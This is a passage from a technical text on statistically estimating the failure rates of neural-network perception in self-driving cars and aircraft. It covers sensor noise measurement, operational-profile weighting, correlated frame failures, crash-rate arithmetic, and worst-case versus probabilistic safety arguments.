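| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 79.6% | 71.6% | 19.4% | 38.0% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 30 points under severe contrast change and 32 under severe fog. Training on noise lowered accuracy under severe contrast change even more. One plausible reason is that low contrast and fog shrink the differences between pixels, and these networks have learned to ignore small differences. For a car that often drives in thick fog, the standard network would be the best of the three, despite having the lowest average accuracy.

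## From failure probability on one image to failure rate in use

A value of $p(x)$ describes one photograph under one assumed perturbation distribution. To convert it into failures per hour of driving or per landing, a tester has to check that the distribution matches the perturbations in the camera's images, average over many images weighted by how often the system encounters them, and allow for neighbouring video frames that fail together. An error at any of these steps can easily be larger than the sampling error of a rare-event estimator.

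### Small errors in the noise level

In the earlier example, a flat failure boundary lies five noise standard deviations from the image, so $p = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. If the camera's real noise is 20% stronger than the tester assumed, the boundary is only 4.17 standard deviations away and $p$ is $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, about fifty times higher. If the noise is 20% weaker, $p$ is about 1,400 times lower.

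Common failures are much less sensitive to the noise level than rare ones. With a boundary 2.33 standard deviations away, noise that is 20% stronger raises $p$ from 1% to 2.6%. At five standard deviations, a 1% error in the noise level changes $p$ by about 26%, so a tester who wants $p$ to within 10% at that distance has to know the noise level to within 0.4%, however good the estimator is.

A tester who measures only the overall noise level can easily miss rare bad conditions. Suppose the noise is as assumed in 99.9% of frames but has twice the standard deviation in the other 0.1%, perhaps because the camera amplifies its signal in dark tunnels. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.15%, but the failure probability rises 23-fold, to $6.5 \times 10^{-6}$, and 96% of the failures happen in the tunnels.

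### Measuring noise, blur and vibration

To measure sensor noise, engineers photograph an evenly lit surface twice at each of several brightness levels and subtract one picture from the other. The surface and any fixed pattern in the sensor cancel out, and the variance of the difference is twice the variance of the noise. The noise variance has a constant part from the electronics and a part that grows in proportion to the light. With a million pixels, the laboratory measurement gives the standard deviation of the noise to within about 0.1%. The remaining uncertainty comes from temperature, amplification and differences between cameras.

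The usual target for measuring blur is a sharp black-and-white edge tilted by a few degrees. Each row of pixels crosses the edge at a slightly different point, so the rows together trace the transition from black to white in steps finer than one pixel. The slope of that transition gives the shape of the blur.

Measuring vibration requires a motion sensor on the camera mount. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view across 1,920 pixels, or 32 pixels per degree. If a bump turns the camera at 20 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image blurs across 6.4 pixels. Repeating the calculation for every frame of a long drive gives a distribution of blur lengths for that car on those roads.

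### The same noise saved as JPEG

A test can give misleading results even when the noise level is right. ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, is available both as ready-made JPEG files and as a program that adds the corruptions in memory. Ford and colleagues used both versions to test an Inception v3 classifier that they had trained on Gaussian noise. With the most severe Gaussian noise, the classifier was right on 57% of photographs when the program added the noise in memory, but on only 10% of the JPEG files with nominally the same noise.

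People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the errors in neighbouring pixels are no longer independent. The network had apparently learned to cope only with the original kind of noise. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network, averaged over five levels of Gaussian noise.

| Training | Noise added in memory | JPEG files |
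|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noise improved results by 27 percentage points on images held in memory, but by fewer than 4 on the compressed files. A car's camera also processes its pictures, typically by removing noise and sharpening edges, and sometimes by compressing them. The tester should add noise to the raw sensor data and then run the car's own processing, because noise added to finished pictures may be of a kind the network never receives in use.

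### How well synthetic weather matches real weather

Laboratory measurements help little with fog, snow or darkness, so researchers usually imitate these conditions with image-processing programs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares such imitations with real photographs. The researchers used models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on the same street photographs. They scored each model on 15 synthetic corruptions of medium severity and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

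| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. That is fair for choosing between models, but a correlation between synthetic and real scores doesn't show that the scores match. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would still be 1. Synthetic frost also predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does, which suggests that part of the correlation arises because some models are better at everything.

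The severity levels also have no probabilities attached. The researchers chose the middle level because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong for a useful test. They did not base the choice on how often fog of that density occurs.

An inexact noise distribution does less harm in training than in measuring a failure rate, as the CIFAR-10 results in the 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues show. An ordinarily trained network classified 89.4% of test images correctly under weak uniform noise and 57.6% under noise about three times as strong. A network trained on the stronger noise scored 88.1% and 89.9%, so the noise level hardly mattered for it, although its accuracy without noise was 5 points lower. For the ordinary network, the choice of noise level changes the measured failure rate from 11% to 42%. The measured rate of rarer failures would be far more sensitive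 to that choice.

### Adding up over images

Once the perturbation distribution is fixed, the simplest summary is the mean of $p(x)$ over images, which Wang and colleagues call the *total statistical robustness metric*. Two classifiers with the same mean can behave very differently. For example, classifier D might fail on one perturbation in a thousand for every image, while classifier E fails on one in ten for 1% of images and never on the rest.

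| Measure | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $p(x)$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of images with $p(x)$ above 0.01 | 0% | 1% |
| 95% quantile of $p(x)$ | 0.001 | 0 |
| Mean of $p(x)$ over the worst 5% of images | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The *95% quantile* is the value that $p(x)$ stays at or below for 95% of images. Here it makes E look better because it doesn't depend on how large $p(x)$ is for the worst 5%. The mean over the worst 5% is the conditional value at risk, which Robey and colleagues used for perturbations of a single image. When computed across images, it reflects E's weakness. The share of images with $p(x)$ above a threshold also reflects it if the threshold is below 0.1.

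If the system saw each image once, D and E would fail equally often and the mean would be enough. But a car sees the same sign in many frames. Suppose the system takes a majority vote over ten frames with independent noise, and misreads the sign if at least six are wrong. D misreads about two signs in $10^{16}$. E misreads 1.5 in a million, all among the 1% of signs that are difficult for it.

One random perturbation per image is enough to measure the mean, but measuring the tail and finding out which images are fragile takes more. With ten perturbations per image, D would fail once on about 1% of images, and the tester would record a failure rate of 0.1 for each of these and zero for the rest, which is the same as E's true distribution. A few hundred perturbations per image would clearly separate the two classifiers.

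### The robustness margin

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues instead apply a quantile to the worst case. For each correctly classified image, a verifier finds the largest perturbation size within which no failure exists. The *robustness margin* is the largest size that all but a chosen share of these images, such as 5%, can withstand. The more usual measure, adversarial accuracy, is the share of images that pass at a fixed perturbation size. The robustness margin suits a buyer who knows how many bad images are tolerable but cannot judge what a pixel distance means in practice.

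The confidence interval for the margin needs no assumption about the network. The tester sorts the images by the perturbation size they withstand, and the number of images below the true margin then follows a binomial distribution. With 200 images and a share of 5%, the 95% interval runs from the fifth smallest size to the seventeenth. Kielhöfer and colleagues also fitted a lognormal curve to the sizes. On three MNIST networks, reliably identifying which of two networks had the larger margin took at least 200 images with the sorting method and about 100 with the fitted curve.

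If the share of images allowed to fall below the margin is much smaller, say one in a thousand, the sorting method needs about 3,000 images to give any lower limit at 95% confidence. The lognormal curve would give a limit from 100 images, but only by extrapolating beyond the data, much as RoMA's normal curve for $p(x)$ does.

The robustness margin doesn't account for how likely the perturbations are, so a tester can't convert it into a failure rate. The sorting method would work equally well for quantiles of $p(x)$, as long as the estimate for each image is accurate enough.

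### Weighting by use

An average over test images is a failure rate in use only if the images match the operational profile. Dong and colleagues built a *reliability assessment model* that makes the weighting explicit. It estimates the probability that the classifier gets its next input wrong:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, p_i.$$

Here the space of possible inputs is cut into $m$ cells, $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gets it wrong if it does. The calculation has four steps:

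1. Cut the input space into cells so small that every image in a cell has the same correct class. Dong and colleagues measure how close images of different classes come to each other in the data and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate $w_i$ from images collected in use. The program places a small smooth bump on each image and adds the bumps up, a method called *kernel density estimation*.
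3. Estimate $p_i$ by drawing inputs uniformly from the cell, either with plain sampling or with Webb and colleagues' multilevel splitting. The correct class comes from the labelled images in the cell. If the cell contains none, the program uses the classifier's own most frequent answer. If the labels in a cell disagree, it sets $p_i$ to 1.
4. Multiply, add up, and combine the variances of all the estimates into an upper confidence limit for $\lambda$.

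Dong and colleagues first applied the model to points on a square, where the program can examine every cell. The table gives the results for three such data sets.

| Data | Error on test points | Mean of $p_i$, unweighted | Estimate of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data, 62,500 cells | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data, 250,000 cells | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

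In the main example, weighting inputs by how often they occur raises the estimate by more than half, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The low values in the first column are harder to explain. The model assumes that the data follow the operational profile, so the error on test points should estimate $\lambda$ directly. In the sparse example, that error is almost ten times the model's estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low values as a sign that the classifiers are robust. A likelier reason is that most cells contain no labelled points, so the model uses the classifier's own predictions as the correct labels there and counts no errors even in a cell that the classifier gets completely wrong. The gap between the test error and the model's estimate is smallest for the dense data, which is consistent with this explanation.

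### From points to photographs

The space of images has far too many cells to list, so Dong and colleagues train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10) and estimate the density of use from the compressed images. They then measure $p_i$ in small regions around a sample of images and average the results, weighting each by its density.

| Network | Error on test images | Estimate of $\lambda$ |
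|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the standard MNIST network, the unweighted average was higher than the 2.35% test error, so the weights alone lowered the result at least 50-fold. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven operational profile. But the procedure also appears to count frequency of use twice. If the images are a fair sample of use, common scenes already appear more often, and multiplying by density gives them extra weight a second time.

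Suppose a car spends 90% of its time in ordinary scenes, where the classifier fails on 0.1% of images, and 10% in unusual ones, where it fails on 5%. The true failure rate is 0.59%. A fair sample of images already reflects how often each kind of scene occurs, so weighting the images by their probability density counts that frequency twice. If both kinds fill equally large parts of the input space, this double weighting gives a failure rate of 0.16%. Weights are necessary if the images are not a fair sample, perhaps because someone collected equal numbers of each class, but the tester can't estimate the weights from those same images.

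The CIFAR-10 figures also depend on the noise that Dong and colleagues assume. They treat inputs as uniformly distributed within each region and set the region's radius to 0.1, because images of different classes are at least that far apart. This changes each pixel value by up to 25 brightness steps out of 255, much more than the noise from a camera in daylight. By this measure, the adversarially trained network is the more reliable of the two, even though it makes almost twice as many errors on clean images. With realistic noise, the order could well be reversed.

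### The case studies

Dong and colleagues used the model on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector recognises six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate. They also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. For the robot, adversarial training cut average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. The researchers warn that such a large loss can make the robot less reliable overall.

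A third study, of a decision tool for cancer patients with COVID-19, used 11 medical measurements instead of images. The model's estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 plain random draws. This agreement supports the arithmetic but not the operational profile, because both methods use the same profile. None of the studies compares its estimate with failures counted in later use.

Dong and colleagues say it remains difficult to learn the operational profile from sparse data, find the correct class for unlabelled inputs, choose the distribution within a small region, estimate rare failures efficiently, and sample fairly from an enormous number of regions. They also concede that it is hard to justify treating all the $w_i$ and $p_i$ as independent when calculating the confidence limit. They suggest that self-driving cars should be an easier case because companies have recorded millions of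 miles of driving.

### Conditions instead of cells

A coarser division is often more practical. *The missing link* splits driving by conditions that affect perception, such as rain, low sun or the colour of other vehicles. The tester measures the failure rate under each condition and uses data from weather services or vehicle sales figures to find how often each condition occurs. Suppose a classifier has the following failure rates.

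| Condition | Share of driving | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.00001 | 0.0000095 |
| Rain | 4% | 0.0001 | 0.000004 |
| Fog | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The total failure rate is about 0.00011, and fog accounts for 88% of it. If the company moves its cars to a region with fog 3% of the time, the failure rate nearly triples, even with the same software. Most of the testing effort should therefore go into measuring how often fog occurs and how often the software fails in it.

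The frequencies have to apply to the dangerous situations, not just to driving in general. *The missing link* gives the example of rain, which is more common than usual when the road is slippery. A tester who multiplied the overall frequencies of rain and slippery roads would underestimate how often the two occur together.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, account separately for the uncertainty caused by a change of surroundings. From recorded runs, they estimate how often the vision system mistakes one state of the vehicle for another, with a confidence interval for each probability. A program then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe run that these intervals allow. When the vehicle moves somewhere new, they use fresh data to calculate the probability that the error rates there still lie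 within the old intervals. They can then state, for example, "with 90% confidence that the model still holds, at least 99% of runs are safe". If the new surroundings differ, the confidence falls without changing the 99% figure.

This separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single failure rate would mix. However, Peper and colleagues draw new conditions at every time step, an assumption that doesn't hold for a lens that gets dirty and stays dirty.

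### From frames to hours

At 30 frames per second, a camera takes 108,000 frames an hour. If the classifier fails on each with probability $10^{-6}$, it fails about once every nine hours of driving. A single wrong frame seldom matters, because the object-tracking software still has the detections from the previous frame. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches another that has stopped in its lane. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

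How often such runs occur depends on what stays the same from frame to frame. Let $c$ stand for everything that persists over $n$ frames, such as dirt on the lens, the light and the object itself, and let $p(c)$ be the failure probability per frame under those conditions, with fresh noise in every frame. The probability that all $n$ frames fail is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[p(c)^n\bigr],$$

whereas a tester who assumes independent frames would calculate $\bigl(\mathbb{E}_c[p(c)]\bigr)^n$. With an average of $10^{-6}$ per frame, independence gives $10^{-60}$ for ten misses in a row, which is never. But suppose the whole average comes from a dirty lens that is present one millionth of the time and makes every frame fail. Ten misses in a row are then as likely as one, at $10^{-6}$. Even if the dirt is present twice as often and spoils only half the frames, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

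*The missing link* contrasts two causes of this kind. When rain or snow makes a detector misjudge the position of an oncoming car, the errors in successive frames can be treated as independent, but when the cause is the way the car's surface reflects light, the error recurs in every frame. Lighting can also produce long runs of errors. In a surveillance video that *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) examines, the software starts to undercount a group of people as they walk into a dark part of the scene.

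A run of consecutive failures ends when the conditions causing it end. In a simple model, the frame after a failed one also fails with a fixed probability $a$. The table shows how often a run of at least ten failures occurs for different values of $a$, with the overall failure rate held at $10^{-6}$ per frame.

| Chance $a$ that the next frame also fails | Average length of a run | Hours between runs of ten or more |
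|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ (independent) | 1 frame | about $10^{55}$ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 9,500 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 240 |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 1,000 |

Long runs become less frequent again at 0.99 because the same number of failed frames is grouped into fewer, longer runs. These runs last more than three seconds on average, which is worse for the car.

Engineers can estimate $a$ from recorded drives. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes simulators that predict a sensor's error in one frame from its error in the frame before. It reports that non-linear models describe camera errors more accurately than linear ones, and that networks with memory can capture errors that persist for longer. A model with a single fixed $a$ is therefore probably too simple and may well underestimate the longest runs.

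For aircraft, the natural unit is often a landing. Suppose an aircraft uses a camera to find the runway during the last three minutes of its approach, which makes 5,400 frames. If frames fail independently with probability $10^{-6}$, one landing in 185 includes a wrong frame, and the next frame corrects it. The failure rate per frame is the same if the failures come from a drop of water that stays on the lens for the whole approach on one landing in a million, but on that landing the camera never finds the runway.

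### How much evidence a long drive contains

Persistent conditions also reduce what a tester can learn from a drive. Three million independent frames without a failure would show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$, and a camera records that many in 28 hours. But if the light, the weather and the state of the lens change only once a minute, the tester has sampled only about 1,700 sets of conditions. A drive without failures then shows, with the same confidence, only that less than about 0.2% of conditions cause failures.

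Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first appears, so that their inputs are closer to independent. This gives a failure rate per object instead of per frame, and the tester needs the number of objects per hour to convert it to a rate per hour. They leave the reliability of tracking after the first frame to future work. Even first frames are not fully independent, since the same dirty lens can affect a car's images of every sign on its route.

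### From errors to accidents

Many perception errors are harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much speed a car would lose by braking for an object that isn't there, and how hard it would have to brake to avoid an object it missed. They also calculate the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear of a predicted collision. On two sets of recorded driving data, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. Lower thresholds would reduce these shares, and Kaul and colleagues say that their measures don't replace tests in which the car reacts to its own errors.

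*The missing link* obtains a crash rate by multiplying the frequency of a dangerous situation by the probability of a harmful sequence of errors in that situation and the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. In the stopped-car example, suppose that a driverless car meets a stopped car every 50 hours and crashes if its detector misses the stopped car in 14 frames in a row. Suppose also that something about the surface of one stopped car in 10,000 makes the detector miss it in 90% of frames, while the detector misses the others in one frame in a thousand.

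The chance of 14 misses in a row is $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$ for the unusual car and $10^{-42}$ for the rest. The crash rate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.23 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

per hour, or one crash in about 2 million hours. A tester who knew only the average miss rate of 0.00109 per frame and assumed independent frames would get about $7 \times 10^{-44}$ per hour. Improving the detector on ordinary cars would hardly change the crash rate, while halving the number of cars that it persistently misses would halve it.

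## Which quantity can support a safety argument

The crash rate in the stopped-car example is a product of probabilities. A worst-case result can't replace any of them, because it shows that a failure exists but not how often it occurs. This favours the failure probability as evidence of safety. However, each probability depends on assumptions about the road, and a worst-case test needs fewer of them.

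### The argument for failure probability

Webb and colleagues argued for probability when they first applied multilevel splitting to neural networks, and Zhao makes a similar case in more general terms. The argument has four premises:

1. The perturbations that lead to harm occur by chance.
2. The tester knows their distribution well enough.
3. The estimate of the failure probability is valid.
4. The remaining risk is tolerable.

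If all four are true, a system can be called safe even if it has a failure that practically never happens. Dong and colleagues agree with Webb and colleagues that once a worst-case test has found a failure, it gives no further information about how robust the network is. They also agree that every practical application accepts some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a set limit.

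On public roads, worst-case robustness matters for safety as well as security, so Zhao's division, which links worst-case robustness to security and failure probability to safety, does not hold there. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied the car industry's two standard risk procedures, one for accidental hazards and one for attacks, to the networks that interpret a driverless car's camera images. Lack of robustness appeared in both analyses. In one attack scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network interpret the road as empty. They rate the impact of this attack as high and its feasibility as medium, since the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They also include crashes caused by manipulated images in the hazard analysis, and give them the worst rating for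 controllability because there is no driver to take over.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. A crash injures passengers whether or not someone intended it, and a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ under random noise does not protect them from a person who searches for the failure. Assuming that perturbations occur by chance is much safer for a camera inside a locked factory.

The rarer the failures, the more precisely the tester has to know the distribution. When the boundary was five standard deviations away, 20% stronger noise made failures fifty times more likely. The distribution can also change after the test. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions*, warn that a network may come to depend on the lenses, image filters and buffering of its training equipment,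 which can differ from those in the finished car. A new windscreen supplier could therefore invalidate a failure probability that was correct at the time of the test. ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft standard on statistical methods would require developers to keep collecting data from actual use and to check the network against the original thresholds.

An estimate of failure probability is easiest to defend when failures are fairly common. For probabilities down to about one in a million, a tester can use plain sampling and the exact binomial bound, which assume only that the draws are independent. A claim of $10^{-10}$ requires splitting, importance sampling or a fitted curve, so it depends on the sampler having found every important failure region or on the curve having the right tail.

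Engineers decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable using principles that predate machine learning. Zhao and Dong and colleagues mention two. *ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until further reductions cost far more than they are worth. *GALE* ("globally at least equivalent") requires the new system to be at least as safe overall as whatever it replaces, such as a human driver. Suppose a grid search finds that a detector misses pedestrians at one particular tilt, but so rarely that the car is still safer than a human driver. The developer could release the car under GALE, but would have to fix the failure under ALARP if a day of retraining would remove it.

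An acceptable average miss rate can also hide a high risk to a small group. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair and the detector misses half of wheelchair users, those misses add only 0.00005 to the average.

### The argument for the worst case

A worst-case test needs a the set of possible perturbations but not their distribution, which is an advantage when the distribution is unknown or keeps changing. For some perturbations, the set is easier to specify than the distribution. A manufacturer may be able to guarantee that a camera never tilts by more than 5 degrees without knowing how often it tilts by 3 degrees.

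Sensor noise has no such limit. Take a 32 × 32 picture of a speed-limit sign with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each value. A ball that contains all but a millionth of this noise has a radius of about 5.9. Redrawing the "5" as an "8" might mean changing ten pixels, each with three colour values, by 0.8. The length of that change is only

$$\sqrt{30 \times 0.8^2} \approx 4.4.$$

The ball therefore includes pictures that show "80", and a classifier that answered "50" throughout the ball would misclassify them. A sensible worst-case test for pixel noise has to use a ball much smaller than the typical length of the noise.

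Worst-case tests make the most sense when an attacker may choose the input, since attackers don't draw perturbations from a fixed distribution. But the perturbation set has to match what the attacker can do. A certificate for changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value doesn't cover a sticker, which changes fewer values by much more. An attacker could also cover the sign with a bag, which would make it unreadable to any classifier.

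Another argument is that safety engineers traditionally respond to a design fault by finding and removing it, however rarely it causes trouble. They distinguish systematic failures, which are built into the design, from random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part. A neural network normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, and every car with the same software shares its errors. A spare computer protects against a hardware failure, but a second copy of the network makes the same mistake on the same image. ISO/IEC's 2021 overview describes the errors that adversarial examples expose as "built-in malfunctions" that are not simple to fix.

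A design fault can still have a meaningful failure rate, because the inputs that trigger it arrive at random. But even a low rate produces frequent failures in a large enough fleet. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day process about $10^{11}$ frames a day, so a failure with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per frame occurs about 100 times a day. Shared errors can also cause many accidents at once. If a country introduces a new sign that the classifier misreads, every car starts misreading it on the same day.

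Critics of worst-case tests reply that large networks almost always fail somewhere in the perturbation set, so none of them pass. The PRBench results showed that this is nearly true for ordinarily trained networks under pixel noise. The objection is much weaker for perturbations with few parameters, such as shifts. Michaeli and Soudry's redesigned classifier lost only half a percentage point of accuracy under the worst small shift.

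Critics are also right that an attack can miss failures, so finding none doesn't prove there are none. This objection doesn't apply to certificates. When an attack finds a failure, that is conclusive evidence, so attacks are better at refuting safety claims than at supporting them.

### The highest probability over plausible distributions

Testers rarely know the exact distribution, but they usually know something about it. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of distributions that are consistent with their measurements. They can then report the highest failure probability over this set:

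$$\bar p(x) = \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \int_{\Delta} \mathbf{1}[s(x_\delta) \ge 0]\, q(\delta)\, d\delta.$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a single distribution, $\bar p(x)$ is the ordinary failure probability. If it contains every distribution on the perturbation set, $\bar p(x)$ is 1 when any failure exists and 0 otherwise, which is the worst-case result. The 2025 method by Wang and colleagues addresses the cases in between by learning the least favourable distribution in a family.

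Suppose again that a flat failure boundary lies at distance 0.5 from the image. The tester knows only that the noise is Gaussian and independent across values, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 0.08 and 0.12. The failure probability is $\Phi(-0.5/\sigma)$.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Failure probability | Plain draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | $2.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{11}$ |
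| 0.10 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 0.12 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{6}$ |

The probability rises with $\sigma$, so $\bar p$ is $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. This is also the easiest of the three to measure, and it doesn't require splitting.

If the limit is $10^{-6}$, the classifier meets it at the middle noise level but not over the whole interval. It meets the limit for any $\sigma$ up to 0.105, so the developer could measure the noise more precisely and show that $\sigma$ stays below 0.105, or add a monitor that detects noisier images and slows the car down. The developer could also retrain the classifier to move the boundary from 0.5 to 0.57.

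The bound also holds if the noise level varies from frame to frame within the interval. The failure probability is then an average over noise levels, which can't exceed the highest value. If a share $\eta$ of frames has noise outside the interval and the tester knows nothing more about them, the bound becomes

$$p \le (1-\eta)\,\bar p + \eta.$$

With one frame in a thousand outside the interval, the bound is about 0.001, and nearly all of it comes from those frames. Studying them would help far more than a better estimate of $\bar p$.

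Checking the ends of the interval isn't always enough. Suppose a classifier fails at tilts between 3 and 4 degrees. The camera's mount may have slipped by anything from 0 to 7 degrees, and vibration makes the tilt vary around that angle with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. At either end of the range, the failure probability is about $10^{-9}$, but with a slip of 3.5 degrees it is 68%.

A grid search over the tilt would find these failures immediately. Worst-case search is useful here for finding hazards and for challenging the estimate of $\bar p$. As with splitting, a tester can check the estimate against the probability of the region around a known failure, this time calculated under the least favourable plausible distribution. If a real camera could produce the failing image and the failure could cause harm, the developer should also record the failure as a hazard and remove it where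 practical. Most failures that a gradient attack finds in pixel noise are too improbable to affect $\bar p$, but they still belong in the security analysis.

The weakest part of this approach is the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. In the noise example, $\bar p$ is small only because the tester assumed that errors in different pixels are independent. Suppose the tester has measured the noise level of each value but not how the values vary together, and that the direction to the boundary involves all 3,072 values equally. The measurements are then consistent with noise that moves all the values together along that direction. At $\sigma = 0.1$, such noise causes a failure in 46% of frames instead of one in 3.5 million. Real sensors are very unlikely to produce this pattern, but only further measurements or knowledge of the electronics can justify excluding it. Image processing introduces some dependence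 between neighbouring pixels, as the JPEG results showed.

### What each claim needs

Burton and colleagues set out what a developer must show before a test result can support a performance claim. The test images must reveal the relevant faults and represent the inputs in actual use. The measured quantity must track the performance that matters, and the result must extend to inputs outside the test set, including inputs on which the system fails for reasons nobody has thought of.

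Burton and colleagues argue that counting the pedestrians a detector misses wouldn't reveal its reliance on particular body parts. They tested a pedestrian detector on 383 street images from Munich and looked for internal features that respond to the lower half of the body. One such feature was active for about 85% of pedestrians, but for only 5% when the researchers masked the lower half. A feature that responds to legs should switch off when the legs disappear, so the result doesn't show that the detector fails on people behind parked cars. It does suggest hiding the lower body as a perturbation to test.

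The table applies the same reasoning to four common claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption that would defeat the claim if false |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under natural variation | An upper bound on the failure probability over plausible distributions, weighted by conditions of use, and an analysis of how failures lead to accidents | Real conditions stay within the tested range of distributions |
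| Safe under attack | Strong attacks that match an attacker's real options, certificates where possible, and protection outside the classifier | Attackers can make only the changes under test |
| No failure anywhere in a bounded set | A sound certificate for every image that the claim covers | The mathematical model matches the camera and the installed software |
| Better than an earlier version | Both versions tested on the same perturbed images, with separate results for each condition | The test includes the conditions in which the new version is worse |

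Installed software can differ from the tested version even if the network's design is the same. For example, moving a network to a car's computer may change its numerical precision. ISO/IEC's draft recommends a statistical check after such a change.

The comparison with an earlier version is often the easiest to support, because an error in the perturbation distribution affects both versions. Only images on which the two versions disagree affect the result. Suppose the new version corrects 60 of the old version's errors and makes 30 new ones, on independently drawn images. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new version would occur about once in a thousand tests. But most of the 30 new errors might be in fog. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was more accurate on average than the standard one, but lost 32 percentage points in severe fog.

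### The limits of reliability testing

Some safety targets are too strict to confirm by running the system and counting failures. Butler and Finelli (1993) make this case for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in $10^9$ hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is 340,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 systems running continuously. Butler and Finelli also reject combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates to meet the target, because nobody can test whether the programs fail independently at such low rates.

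Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics. Suppose the engineers initially treat every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible, and the system then runs for $T$ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, T e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

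After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Greater confidence has to come from what the engineers knew before the test, for instance from the design or from experience with similar systems.

Targets for cars can be less extreme. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) put the accident rate of an average driver in Germany at about $10^{-5}$ per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches this rate takes 300,000 hours without an accident, which a thousand cars driving ten hours a day would complete in a month. Popov and colleagues still consider test driving alone impractical before mass deployment, because of its cost and possibly its risk to the public. They also expect the target to be stricter than the average driver's record. A major software update could require restarting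 the count of accident-free hours.

Multilevel splitting can estimate a failure probability of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ with $9 \times 10^7$ network calls, but the estimate applies only to the assumed perturbation distribution. Unless the developer has other grounds for trusting the distribution's far tail, confirming that tail would take about as many real images as testing the classifier directly.

Even a little doubt about the assumptions can outweigh the estimate. Suppose splitting gives $10^{-10}$, but the engineers see a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is $10^{-4}$. The expected failure probability is then

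$$0.99 \times 10^{-10} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-6},$$

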